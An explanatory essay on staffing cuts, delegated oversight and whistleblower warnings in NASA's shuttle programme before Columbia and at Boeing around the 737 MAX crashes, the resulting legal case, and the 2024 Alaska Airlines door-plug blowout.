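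In early 1991, less than three years after shuttle flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the programme's costs by 3 to 5 per cent a year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced this to a feeling that the agency had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and that too many layers of inspection had made safety bloated and expensive. Presidents' budget requests for the shuttle fell from $4.13 billion for 1993 to $2.98 billion for 1998. After inflation, the shuttle's budget fell by about 40 per cent in a decade, while NASA's total budget fell by 13 per cent. One reason was that from 1994 the White House budget office made NASA pay for the International Space Station's cost overruns from its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme.

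Wages were the obvious place to save, because thousands of people worked on each flight. The Board published NASA's own figures for everyone employed on the shuttle, of whom safety staff were only a part:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 1995 | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 1,330 | 1,248 | 841 | 798 | 738 |
| Kennedy | 1,373 | 1,018 | 691 | 626 | 615 |
| Marshall | 874 | 576 | 379 | 336 | 337 |
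| Headquarters | 120 | 62 | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| Two smaller centres | 84 | 55 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| All NASA staff | 3,781 | 2,959 | 1,954 | 1,786 | 1,718 |
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 22,387 | 16,700 | 16,065 | 15,744 |

NASA's staff fell by 55 per cent and its contractors' by 40 per cent. The difference matters because NASA's employees oversaw the contractors. The table can't show how many safety posts disappeared, although people sometimes quote these figures as cuts to safety.

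Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, wanted its engineers to work on new spacecraft instead of routine shuttle flights. In 1994 he told an audience that the safety warnings he heard whenever he asked for cuts were "a bunch of crap". In March 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, supported him. It called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and advised NASA to hand operations to a single company and reduce its safety and quality staff "without reducing safety". NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

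That August José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton and called the plan the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. Two teams of engineers, one from NASA and one from the contractor, had always checked each other's work on a shuttle before launch. Garcia feared that NASA would abolish its own team to save money. His claim, made more than seven years before the Columbia accident, was purely about resources.

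NASA went ahead, and in October 1996 United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, signed the main contract and took over many inspections. The company had to meet safety conditions before earning any performance fee, and it kept 35 per cent of whatever it saved. NASA moved from what it called "oversight" (inspecting the work) to "insight" (relying more on reviews and statistics), and cut compulsory inspection points by more than half.

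For some years the evidence did not clearly favour the critics. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that NASA's early savings came mainly from greater efficiency. In November 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had been scathing the year before, concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. But in July 1999 a shuttle flight had two close calls, and a team led by Harry McDonald, director of another NASA centre, investigated. It reported that cost-cutting was eroding risk management and that NASA was only "one-deep" in some important technical areas. Kennedy's director, Roy Bridges, threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his staff, especially safety staff. NASA stopped shrinking in early 2000 and planned to hire several hundred people.

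Garcia was right that NASA was removing checks, but the Board judged that safety practices on the shop floor, where he had expected trouble, were effective. It found the serious weakness among the people higher up who decided what counted as a danger.

### The pictures nobody took

When Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and hit a wing. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's, foam had hit a booster, and NASA had launched the next shuttle without a good explanation. During Columbia's flight, the head of the Mission Management Team, which made the main decisions while a shuttle was in orbit, looked up the argument for that launch and called it "lousy" in an email.

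Engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team, co-chaired by Rodney Rocha, to estimate the damage. The team wanted images of Columbia in orbit, but the shuttle programme's managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the managers had classed the damage as something to repair after landing long before anyone had analysed it. They were also convinced, without studying the question, that nothing could be done for a damaged shuttle in orbit. They spent at least as much time making sure people followed the proper channels as finding out why anyone wanted images.

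The refusal meant the engineers had to prove that Columbia was in danger without the images that might have proved it. Thiokol's engineers had faced much the same demand in 1986. Rocha's team relied instead on Crater, a computer model of debris damage, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could reliably handle. The Boeing engineers in Houston who ran it had recently taken over the job from a more experienced group in California, and this was their first mission without that group's guidance. The shuttle programme had predicted three months earlier that the move would increase the risk, but nobody called the California group.

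The team took 40 minutes to present its results to the engineers supporting the flight. The Mission Management Team spent three minutes on them, and its leader hurried towards the conclusion that the strike posed no threat to the flight.

Rocha and other engineers were more worried than this suggests. They exchanged emails about what the damage might do during landing, and some ran simulated landings with a burst tyre after hours at another NASA centre. None of those emails reached the Mission Management Team. The Board attributed this to distance and rank, and did not single out Rocha for blame. That seems fair, since Boisjoly had argued his case directly to managers and lost, and a bolder email might not have got the pictures.

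Safety staff could have taken up the engineers' request for images of Columbia's wing. None had been on the 1986 call about whether to launch Challenger, but in 2003 they were on the Debris Assessment Team, in the engineers' support room and on the Mission Management Team. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were "largely silent" in all three.

### Why the safety staff could not stop anything

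The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found an agency quite different from the one NASA described in its first briefings, where any employee could halt work at the first sign of trouble. Kennedy had put its safety staff under the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch, the arrangement the Rogers Commission had condemned. At Johnson, one official held four safety roles for the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch he organised a safety review for headquarters, so he had to give an independent opinion of his own work. The shuttle programme manager, who was responsible for the programme's safety, had only one person on safety staff.

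The people in charge were not necessarily indifferent to safety. O'Connor, the astronaut who had led the flight safety panel after Challenger, later ran the shuttle programme from headquarters. He resigned in 1996 when Goldin moved the programme's management back to Houston, which O'Connor regarded as a return to the flawed structure used before Challenger. In 2002, within a year of Columbia's last flight, he came back to NASA's top safety job, associate administrator for safety. The job covered policy, advice, coordination and budgets, but it did not put him in command of the people doing the safety work.

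The Board criticised "chronic understaffing" as well as poor structure, and it saw how the two combined. Safety staff lacked the means to do detailed studies of their own, so they could only approve the work of the programme's engineers or object in meetings where the engineers nearly always had more information. If they had been given a veto but no analysts, they would have had to guess when to use it.

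The Board compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine safety programme. A submarine manager who wanted to relax a safety requirement needed the consent of both the organisation that set the requirements and another that verified compliance. In the shuttle programme, the same managers controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers that let a shuttle fly without meeting them. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

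The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation as evidence that independence works. This non-profit checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no stake in their cost or schedule. Launches under this system failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. Military and commercial launches differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be due to independent checking.

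The Board recommended a new technical authority that would set the shuttle's requirements, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to fly. Only this authority could grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's entire safety organisation, as the Rogers Commission had recommended 17 years earlier.

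## Warnings inside Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes and the inquiries that followed

After the loss of Columbia, investigators wanted NASA's technical requirements to be controlled by people with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The system for American airliners, delegated certification, is closer to the opposite, because the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking of a new design. Boeing calls these employees *authorised representatives*.

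The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how this worked on the 737 MAX. The committee began investigating within days of the second crash. In 18 months it held five hearings, conducted about two dozen official interviews and collected some 600,000 pages of documents, including files from Boeing, its regulator and its customers. Democratic staff wrote the report, so its harsher judgements are those of one party. The emails and slides it quotes are harder to dismiss, because Boeing's employees wrote most of them before either crash.

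### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the MAX, the fourth generation of the 737, under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. The original 737 was certified in 1967. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (*MCAS*), which relied on an *angle-of-attack sensor* to measure the angle at which the plane met the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

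The plane had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor gave a wrong reading, MCAS would push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. It could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

In October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the plane's next flight, the sensor's false readings triggered MCAS, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's controls. The captain's log entry listed several warnings but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people.

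Pilots had little chance of knowing about MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing's programme managers approved a redesign that gave it more power over the stabiliser at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the redesign and later told the committee that he had not known MCAS depended on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

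### Pressure on the regulator's representatives

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives about pressure at work. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The survey is good evidence that the pressure existed, because Boeing conducted it for its own use two years before the first crash. But it can't show whether the pressure led anyone to approve an unsafe design.

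The committee also found four cases in which, it concluded, representatives had failed to act in the FAA's interests:

| Date | What representatives knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2018 | A test pilot had been slow to respond when MCAS came on wrongly in a simulator | At least four knew, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, partly to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | One agreed to the plan |
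| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly and act on false sensor readings | One raised concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA |
| 2017 | An alert meant to warn pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | One agreed to put off the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA |

In the simulator test, the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sharing the documents with the FAA and that no rule had required it to.

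The committee conceded that not all four cases broke FAA rules or guidance. That arguably makes them more worrying, because a representative could follow the rules and still leave the FAA unaware of something it badly needed to know.

The 2016 case is the closest thing at Boeing to Boisjoly's memo about the shuttle's O-rings. In December 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot's adjustments during a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted these concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. The crews in both crashes later faced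 that situation. The survey can't show why the 2016 warning stayed inside the company. The representative may have felt under pressure or may simply have been persuaded by the test pilots.

In a draft survey from February 2020, 43 per cent of respondents in the FAA's aviation safety organisation said the agency delegated too many certification activities to industry, and 49 per cent believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, had acknowledged in May 2019 that MCAS should have been classed as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny. Both Boeing and the FAA nevertheless suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations were at fault if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months.

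The Transportation Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, also examined the certification. In June 2020 the office published a timeline of the process and of the response to the Lion Air crash. In a second report, in February 2021, it concluded that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight of the MAX, and that Boeing's arrangement did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. Two official inquiries therefore substantiated the claim about the representatives' position, but neither could show how the MAX would have turned out if the representatives had been free of pressure.

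### Ewbank and the rejected airspeed system

Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019 accusing Boeing's management of caring more about cost and schedule than about safety or quality. He had waited until after both crashes because he feared retaliation, according to Fox Business' *Boeing cut 737 Max safety system to save money*. CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019) reports that Boeing gave the complaint to the Justice Department. When newspapers published the complaint's contents that October, the company declined to confirm that it existed, according to Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max*.

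The complaint centred on *synthetic airspeed*, a backup estimate of an aircraft's speed. Aircraft normally calculate their speed from the air pressure in small tubes on the nose. For the backup estimate, a computer uses other information, such as satellite positioning, the wind and the angle of attack. Because the calculation uses the angle-of-attack sensors, it can also help reveal when one of them has failed. Boeing's 787 already had the system. According to HeraldNet, Ewbank wrote that managers had twice refused to add it to the MAX because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", and that Teal then refused a third time for the same reasons.

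The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found documents that support much of this. In February 2013 one of Boeing's technical pilots warned in an email that making synthetic airspeed standard would probably endanger the programme's aim of "Level B" training, which would let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without using a simulator. In March 2014 an internal Boeing document recommended adding the system to both models at the next suitable software update. It noted that the 737 was the only Boeing model with no way to replace false air data on a pilot's display with correct data.

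These records show that Boeing's engineers wanted the system and that one objection to it was training. The committee relied on newspaper accounts of Ewbank's complaint for its description of the three refusals and Teal's part in them. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee that he first heard of the proposal from the press. He also said that Boeing sometimes rejected changes because of schedule or cost, or because they were not required.

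The objections about training and cost were partly the same objection. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA had required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between

200 × $1 million = $200 million and 391 × $1 million = $391 million

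on this one contract. Boeing did not recommend simulator training for all MAX pilots until January 2020, when it also announced that its recommendation took account of test results.

It is much less certain that synthetic airspeed would have saved anyone. Ewbank wasn't sure when he filed the complaint, according to Plant. By June 2020 he believed it might have prevented the crashes, HeraldNet reported. The committee thought the system might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed. But it noted that the Ethiopian Airlines pilots had diagnosed the problem correctly and still lost control. An extra clue would have helped them little. Both planes might have survived if Boeing had also programmed MCAS to ignore a sensor that failed the check, but that would have been a further design decision.

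Ewbank made other allegations that are harder to check. In a letter to a Senate committee in June 2020, he recalled that a manager arguing against synthetic airspeed in 2015 had said, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." His ethics complaint also alleged that Boeing had hidden data on in-flight safety incidents from European regulators. The House committee repeated both allegations but made no finding on either.

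Neither Ewbank's complaint nor the survey included a claim that a particular safety team had too few people. The House committee did find one somewhat similar cut. In 2012 Boeing removed 2,000 hours, about one person's work for a year, from the MAX's avionics regression testing, in which engineers check that changes to the electronics have not broken something that used to work. Boeing also considered cutting 3,000 hours from flight test support and 8,000 from an engineering simulator. Nobody can judge whether enough testing remained without knowing how many hours were left, and the committee did not trace either crash to the cut.

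### Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson warned about how Boeing built the plane. He had spent 30 years in the US Navy and its reserves, and in 2018 he was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing assembled the MAX. The company was raising its output of 737s from 47 a month to 52 and hoped to reach 57 the following year. Some suppliers couldn't keep up, so workers had to leave planes unfinished and return to them when the parts arrived, which made mistakes more likely.

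On 9 June 2018 Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme, to say that 38 unfinished planes were standing outside the factory. His main concerns were that the workers were exhausted and that the schedule was putting them under pressure. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, and said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane.

Campbell met Pierson five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would temporarily halt production over safety problems like these, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production and brought back retired employees to help. Pierson took early retirement in August, and the Lion Air plane crashed at the end of October.

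The email, written at the time, proves that the head of the 737 programme knew of Pierson's concerns more than four months before the first crash. Pierson's testimony is the only evidence for Campbell's remark about profit. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that production pressure had harmed the quality and safety of the MAX programme, and it criticised Boeing for not investigating Pierson's concerns thoroughly. In January 2018 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had told financial analysts that the company was seeing no problems "out of the ordinary" on the production line. That was more than four months before Pierson's email, so the two statements don't directly contradict each other.

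Pierson also came to believe that factory defects had contributed to the crashes. When he testified in December 2019, Boeing called any such link unfounded and said that none of the authorities investigating the crashes had found one. The House committee attributed the crashes to false sensor readings that triggered MCAS, and it identified no mistake at Renton that had caused those readings. Its findings did, however, place Pierson's retirement and the Lion Air crash side by side, which suggests a connection.

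The evidence from Indonesia counts against Pierson's theory. The sensor that misled MCAS on the Lion Air plane had previously flown on another aircraft, and a repair company in Florida had rebuilt it in 2017. The FAA later revoked that company's certificate for failing to complete and keep required records. Indonesia's investigators also rejected the mechanic's photographs as proof of a proper installation because they showed a different plane. None of this happened at Renton. Pierson's theory would have to explain why a nearly new plane needed a replacement sensor, and the fault that led to the replacement could conceivably go back to the factory.

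The Ethiopian crash is more contested. According to the investigators' interim report of March 2020, the plane had no known technical problems before its left sensor began giving false readings shortly after take-off. In their final report of December 2022, they blamed the readings on an electrical fault that probably dated from the plane's production. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which had taken part in the investigation, publicly disagreed in January 2023, concluding that something had struck the sensor, most likely a bird.

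The official Ethiopian inquiry partly supported Pierson on one crash, but an American agency rejected its reasoning. Neither was fully independent, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the plane was built and certified in the United States. Even if the Ethiopians are right about the wiring, that doesn't show that tired workers in Renton caused the fault. Pierson's warning about conditions in the factory is well supported, but his explanation of the crashes remains unproven. Whatever caused the bad readings, a single faulty sensor could bring down the plane only because of how Boeing had designed MCAS.

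### The criminal case against Boeing

The Justice Department investigated Boeing for two years and charged it on 7 January 2021 with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them, the pilot Mark Forkner. The charge against Boeing was much narrower than the insiders' complaints. It concerned what Boeing had told the FAA, not which safety features it had left off the plane, although prosecutors had had Ewbank's complaint since 2019.

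The Department of Justice filed an agreement to defer prosecution on the day it charged Boeing. In the agreement, Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts described in the charge. Two years later, the company pleaded not guilty at a hearing, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Before that hearing, in October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" relatives of people killed in both crashes, which gave the relatives legal rights as crime victims. No court in the case came closer to deciding that Boeing's conduct led to the deaths. The ruling tied the deaths to the deception of the FAA and did not address cost-cutting or factory conditions.

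In May 2024, four months after the door-plug blowout, the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing said it believed it had honoured the terms. No judge or jury tested the prosecutors' finding. It concerned compliance with fraud law, so it isn't evidence that Boeing's engineering or inspection was inadequate.

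That July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December. Fortune (2025) reported in September that references to diversity initiatives had made him hesitate, and that his refusal helped the company because it was now free to contest the charge. Prosecutors and Boeing negotiated again for six months and on 29 May 2025 signed an agreement under which the government would drop the case and Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this sum as a mix of fines, compensation for the families and spending on safety and quality. Prosecutors could bring the charge back if Boeing broke the new agreement.

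Fortune (2025) reported in November that the department had argued a trial might end with a verdict that spared Boeing any further punishment. O'Connor dismissed the charge that month but did not endorse the agreement. He found that the government had not acted in bad faith and had given reasons for its decision. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, wrote at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the judge had considered the agreement contrary to the public interest but had seen no legal basis for blocking it.

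Thirty-one families asked the Fifth Circuit to revive the criminal case against Boeing. In March 2026 the court ruled that prosecutors had consulted the families as the law required and that it had no power to review whether dropping the charge was right. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). At the start of September, payments were about to begin from a $444.5 million fund for the estates of the 346 people killed (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). That averages about $1.28 million per estate.

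## Boeing factory quality claims and the 2024 door-plug blowout

The factory inspectors who objected to Boeing's plans in early 2019 complained about the number of inspectors, and their complaint is the most direct claim about resources that anyone has made against the company. Ewbank and Pierson said little about how many inspectors Boeing employed.

### The plan to cut inspectors

At the start of 2019 Boeing had just over 3,000 quality inspectors in the Seattle area, who checked and signed off mechanics' work on the tens of thousands of jobs that go into an aircraft. Gates (2019), in *Boeing revamps quality control*, reported that Boeing had outlined to the machinists' union a plan to drop thousands of these checks. The plan would cut the number of inspectors by roughly 30 per cent, to little more than 2,000, by the end of 2020. The Hill reported that Boeing was still going ahead with the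 plan after the MAX crashes.

Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, Boeing's vice president of quality, had spent more than 32 years in the car industry. He wanted mechanics to do each job right the first time rather than rely on others to find their mistakes, and he expected new tools to help. One tool measured the gaps where a 787's wing meets its body and sent the measurements straight to the workshop that made the filler pieces. Inspectors checked this work on every aircraft until the data showed few defects, and after that only periodically. Gonzalez-Beltran said inspections caught at best 87 per cent of defects. An internal chart showed defects per aircraft had fallen by 20 per cent in 2018. In its notes for managers, Boeing listed another benefit, that mechanics would no longer have to wait for an inspector.

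These figures allow a rough check of the argument. Suppose mechanics make 100 defects and inspectors catch 87 of them. Now suppose mechanics make 20 per cent fewer defects and nobody inspects the work. The defects that stay in the aircraft are

100 × (1 − 0.87) = 13 with inspection, and 100 × (1 − 0.20) = 80 without it.

Without inspectors, mechanics would have to make 87 per cent fewer defects to achieve the same quality. This calculation is harsh on Boeing, because the company said it would rely on sampling where its data showed defects were already rare, and mechanics would also check their own work. But a 20 per cent improvement across the factories could not by itself justify the plan.

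The union still doubted the improvement. Its newspaper accused Boeing of "essentially masking defects" by pressing inspectors to have faults fixed without recording them. Two inspectors interviewed anonymously for *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* (Gates, 2019) agreed. One added that new hires with almost no experience had replaced many older mechanics, so he expected more defects. Gates also reported that inspectors pointed to a recent quality audit that had missed one of its targets, which is fairly weak evidence.

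The FAA provided better evidence. In December 2018 it substantiated a whistleblower's complaint about an electrical workshop in Everett, north of Seattle. After inspectors there gave final approval to bundles of wiring, employees had reworked the wiring without recording the changes. The FAA noted that it had substantiated a similar complaint before. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases of people not following procedure. The cases show that Boeing's defect counts could be too low, though they don't prove that it had too few inspectors.

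Boeing later reversed part of the plan. The machinists' union, IAM, won full-time representatives with access to Boeing's data and the right to propose bringing checks back. The union says Boeing restored inspections of thousands of precisely drilled holes, among other work, and recalled many laid-off inspectors, but it gives no total for either. Gonzalez-Beltran had said he expected no job losses from the plan. Those inspectors may have lost their jobs for other reasons, since Boeing also laid off many people during the pandemic. The restored checks suggest that Boeing accepted some of the union's objections, but they fall well short of showing that 2,000 inspectors would have been too few.

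### Five insiders and what became of their claims

Five other people who worked on quality made more specific allegations. Three worked for Boeing and two for Spirit AeroSystems, the Kansas company that made the 737's fuselage.

| Insider | Allegation | Evidence offered | Who examined it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Barnett, quality manager at the 787 factory in South Carolina | Defective parts went missing, and metal slivers lay near wiring | His own observations and complaints | FAA, 2017 | Partly upheld. The FAA found that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 substandard parts, and it told the company to clear slivers before delivery. It could not substantiate a claim that Boeing had ignored faulty oxygen bottles |
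| Sam Salehpour, quality engineer | Boeing left gaps between 787 fuselage sections that were wider than its own limit | His analysis of Boeing's measurements | FAA; Senate subcommittee, April 2024 | Boeing disputed it, and the FAA had published no finding by the hearing |
| Sam Mohawk, quality investigator at Renton | Boeing lost hundreds of substandard 737 parts and hid others from the FAA | A complaint to the federal workplace safety agency | Senate subcommittee, June 2024 | Boeing said it was reviewing the claims, and no regulator had published a finding by the hearing |
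| Joshua Dean, quality auditor at Spirit | Managers ignored badly drilled holes in the bulkhead that seals the rear of the 737's cabin | His audit work in 2022 | Spirit and Boeing | The companies disclosed the defect in August 2023, which did not settle whether managers had ignored him |
| Santiago Paredes, inspector at Spirit | Managers pressed him to report fewer defects | His own account of his work | Spirit | Spirit disagreed with his claims, and disclosure of the bulkhead defect did not test them |

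Barnett's claim about missing parts and Dean's claim about the holes have the strongest support, because other people confirmed the physical problem in each case. Barnett also brought a retaliation case against Boeing.

Boeing responded to Salehpour in April 2024 by telling reporters that it had put a 787 fuselage through 165,000 simulated flights, nearly four times the 44,000 it had designed the aircraft for, and had found no fatigue. It also said that inspections of hundreds of 787s in service had found none. This is strong evidence that the design is durable. However, the test refutes Salehpour's claim fully only if the test fuselage had gaps as wide as those he said he had found. The inspections are also limited because the oldest 787s were still far from the end of their working lives.

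Boeing's own documents give some support to Mohawk and the two Spirit employees. The Delaware judge Zurn (2026) summarised many of them when deciding a shareholder suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, and described reports to directors about flaws in Spirit's fuselages and a plan for about twelve repair stations to fix them. In August 2023 directors also heard of a risk that workers had installed unapproved parts. These reports make it more believable that bad parts were a problem. But they give little support to the claims of concealment, because managers who tell their directors about defects are not obviously hiding them.

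The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held two hearings on Boeing in 2024. Salehpour and Pierson testified at the first, on 17 April. At the second, on 18 June, senators questioned Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, who conceded that the company's culture was "far from perfect". The subcommittee published Mohawk's allegations at the same time. The hearings put the insiders' claims on the public record and made Boeing respond to them, but the senators did not measure fuselage gaps or count missing parts themselves.

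### How the bolts went missing

On 5 January 2024, a door plug beside row 26 blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet (4,500 metres) as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The force pushed the captain's head forward and threw open the cockpit door. A mother told a flight attendant that she thought her 15-year-old son had gone out through the hole, but he had moved to another seat. The plane landed safely. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

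The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 17 months and gave its full account in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Such plugs are about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Four bolts stop each one from sliding upwards. If it slides far enough, it comes free of the fittings that hold it against cabin air pressure. Spirit had installed the plug with its bolts before sending the fuselage to Renton, where it arrived on 31 August 2023.

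The next day Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. A supplier to Spirit had installed them, so Spirit's contractors at Renton had to fix them. On 6 September a contractor recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's inspectors found that somebody had "just painted over" them. Spirit said the contractor had confused the plane with another one. Spirit then declared the rivets acceptable, but Boeing rejected them again on 11 September.

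Replacing the rivets meant opening the plug, which only Boeing's door team could do. By 17 September the problem had reached the third level of management, and someone had warned in Boeing's tracking system that if anything had to come off, "a removal needs to [be] written first". This meant a *removal record*, which lists the steps for putting a part back and requires the right people to sign them off, including an inspector where necessary.

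Somebody opened the plug on the morning of 18 September without creating that record. The one member of the door team who regularly opened plugs was on leave that day and the next. That evening's shift needed to move the stand the open plug was lying on, so a worker from another team pulled the plug up with a strap and left it hanging. Spirit's contractors finished the rivets on 19 September. Somebody then closed the plug between 5.10 and 6.38 p.m., when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph one employee sent another at about 6.39 shows the plug shut, with no bolts in the three visible bolt locations.

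The following day an inspector gave final approval to the work that had turned up the bad rivets. She told the NTSB that she had checked that the other signatures were complete but had not looked at the plane. By then the cabin's wall panels covered the plug. During later flights the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch until it came loose over Oregon. Any one of the four bolts could have held it in place, according to Michigan Public (2025).

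The NTSB never found the bolts, but it had good physical evidence that they were missing before the accident. The bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore free, and faint outlines of washers showed that somebody had once fitted the bolts. Investigators could not find out who had opened or closed the plug. Nobody who gave a statement admitted knowing, and Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days. In June 2024 Boeing told journalists it knew that the crew that moves planes out of the factory had closed the plug. The NTSB cut off the company's access to investigation information because it had spoken to the press without permission. At a hearing that August, the executive who had made the claim agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed the plug.

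### Whether staffing caused the blowout

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate "training, guidance, and oversight" for its factory workers. It also blamed the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix a recurring problem.

The 2019 inspector cuts do not explain the missed inspection very well. Boeing still required an inspection after somebody opened a plug, but inspectors would learn that it was needed from a removal record, and nobody had made one. Boeing had also inspected that part of the fuselage for faults such as open holes before anyone opened the plug. The NTSB thought that if workers had properly marked that inspection as unfinished, an inspector might have repeated it and noticed the missing bolts. More inspectors would have helped only if one had happened to look behind the wall panels in time.

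Inexperience is a better explanation than headcount. After the MAX crashes, Boeing slowed production and stopped replacing people who left, and it lost many of its older workers in the pandemic. From 2022 it hired quickly to raise production again, often taking people with no background in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of its workers with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from about half to 25 or 30 per cent. Investigators interviewed five of the 24 people on the door team. One had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years and the other four for less than two, and none of those four had ever opened a plug. They learned on the job, and Boeing had no list of tasks they had to master. The NTSB criticised the company for never assessing the risk of relying on such an inexperienced workforce.

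Boeing's instructions for removing parts were also poor. They ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing revised them substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and Boeing or the FAA raised 16 compliance problems involving them between 2018 and 2023. Employees made 35 internal reports about them between January 2019 and April 2024, although some may have come after the blowout. In June 2023, three months before workers opened the plug, Boeing began a formal review of the risks of removing parts, but it had not finished when the plug blew out. At a meeting to discuss the findings, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the safety problems "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

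This evidence makes the NTSB's explanation plausible but leaves a gap. Investigators never identified who opened the plug, so they could not establish that this person lacked training or had misunderstood the rules, as the NTSB acknowledged. Every door team member the NTSB interviewed had created a removal record before, and the requirement for one was explicit in the note of 17 September. Someone may have known the rule and skipped it. The NTSB answered that Boeing's system made such a mistake more likely and gave the company little chance of catching it.

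It is also hard to say how often workers opened plugs without a record, because a search of Boeing's files can't find undocumented openings. The files held 62 properly documented cases on 28 aircraft since 2018. After the blowout, inspectors checked other planes from a grounded group of 171 and found all the bolts in place on each one. Closing a plug without its bolts must therefore have been rare, even though Boeing often had trouble with its removal records.

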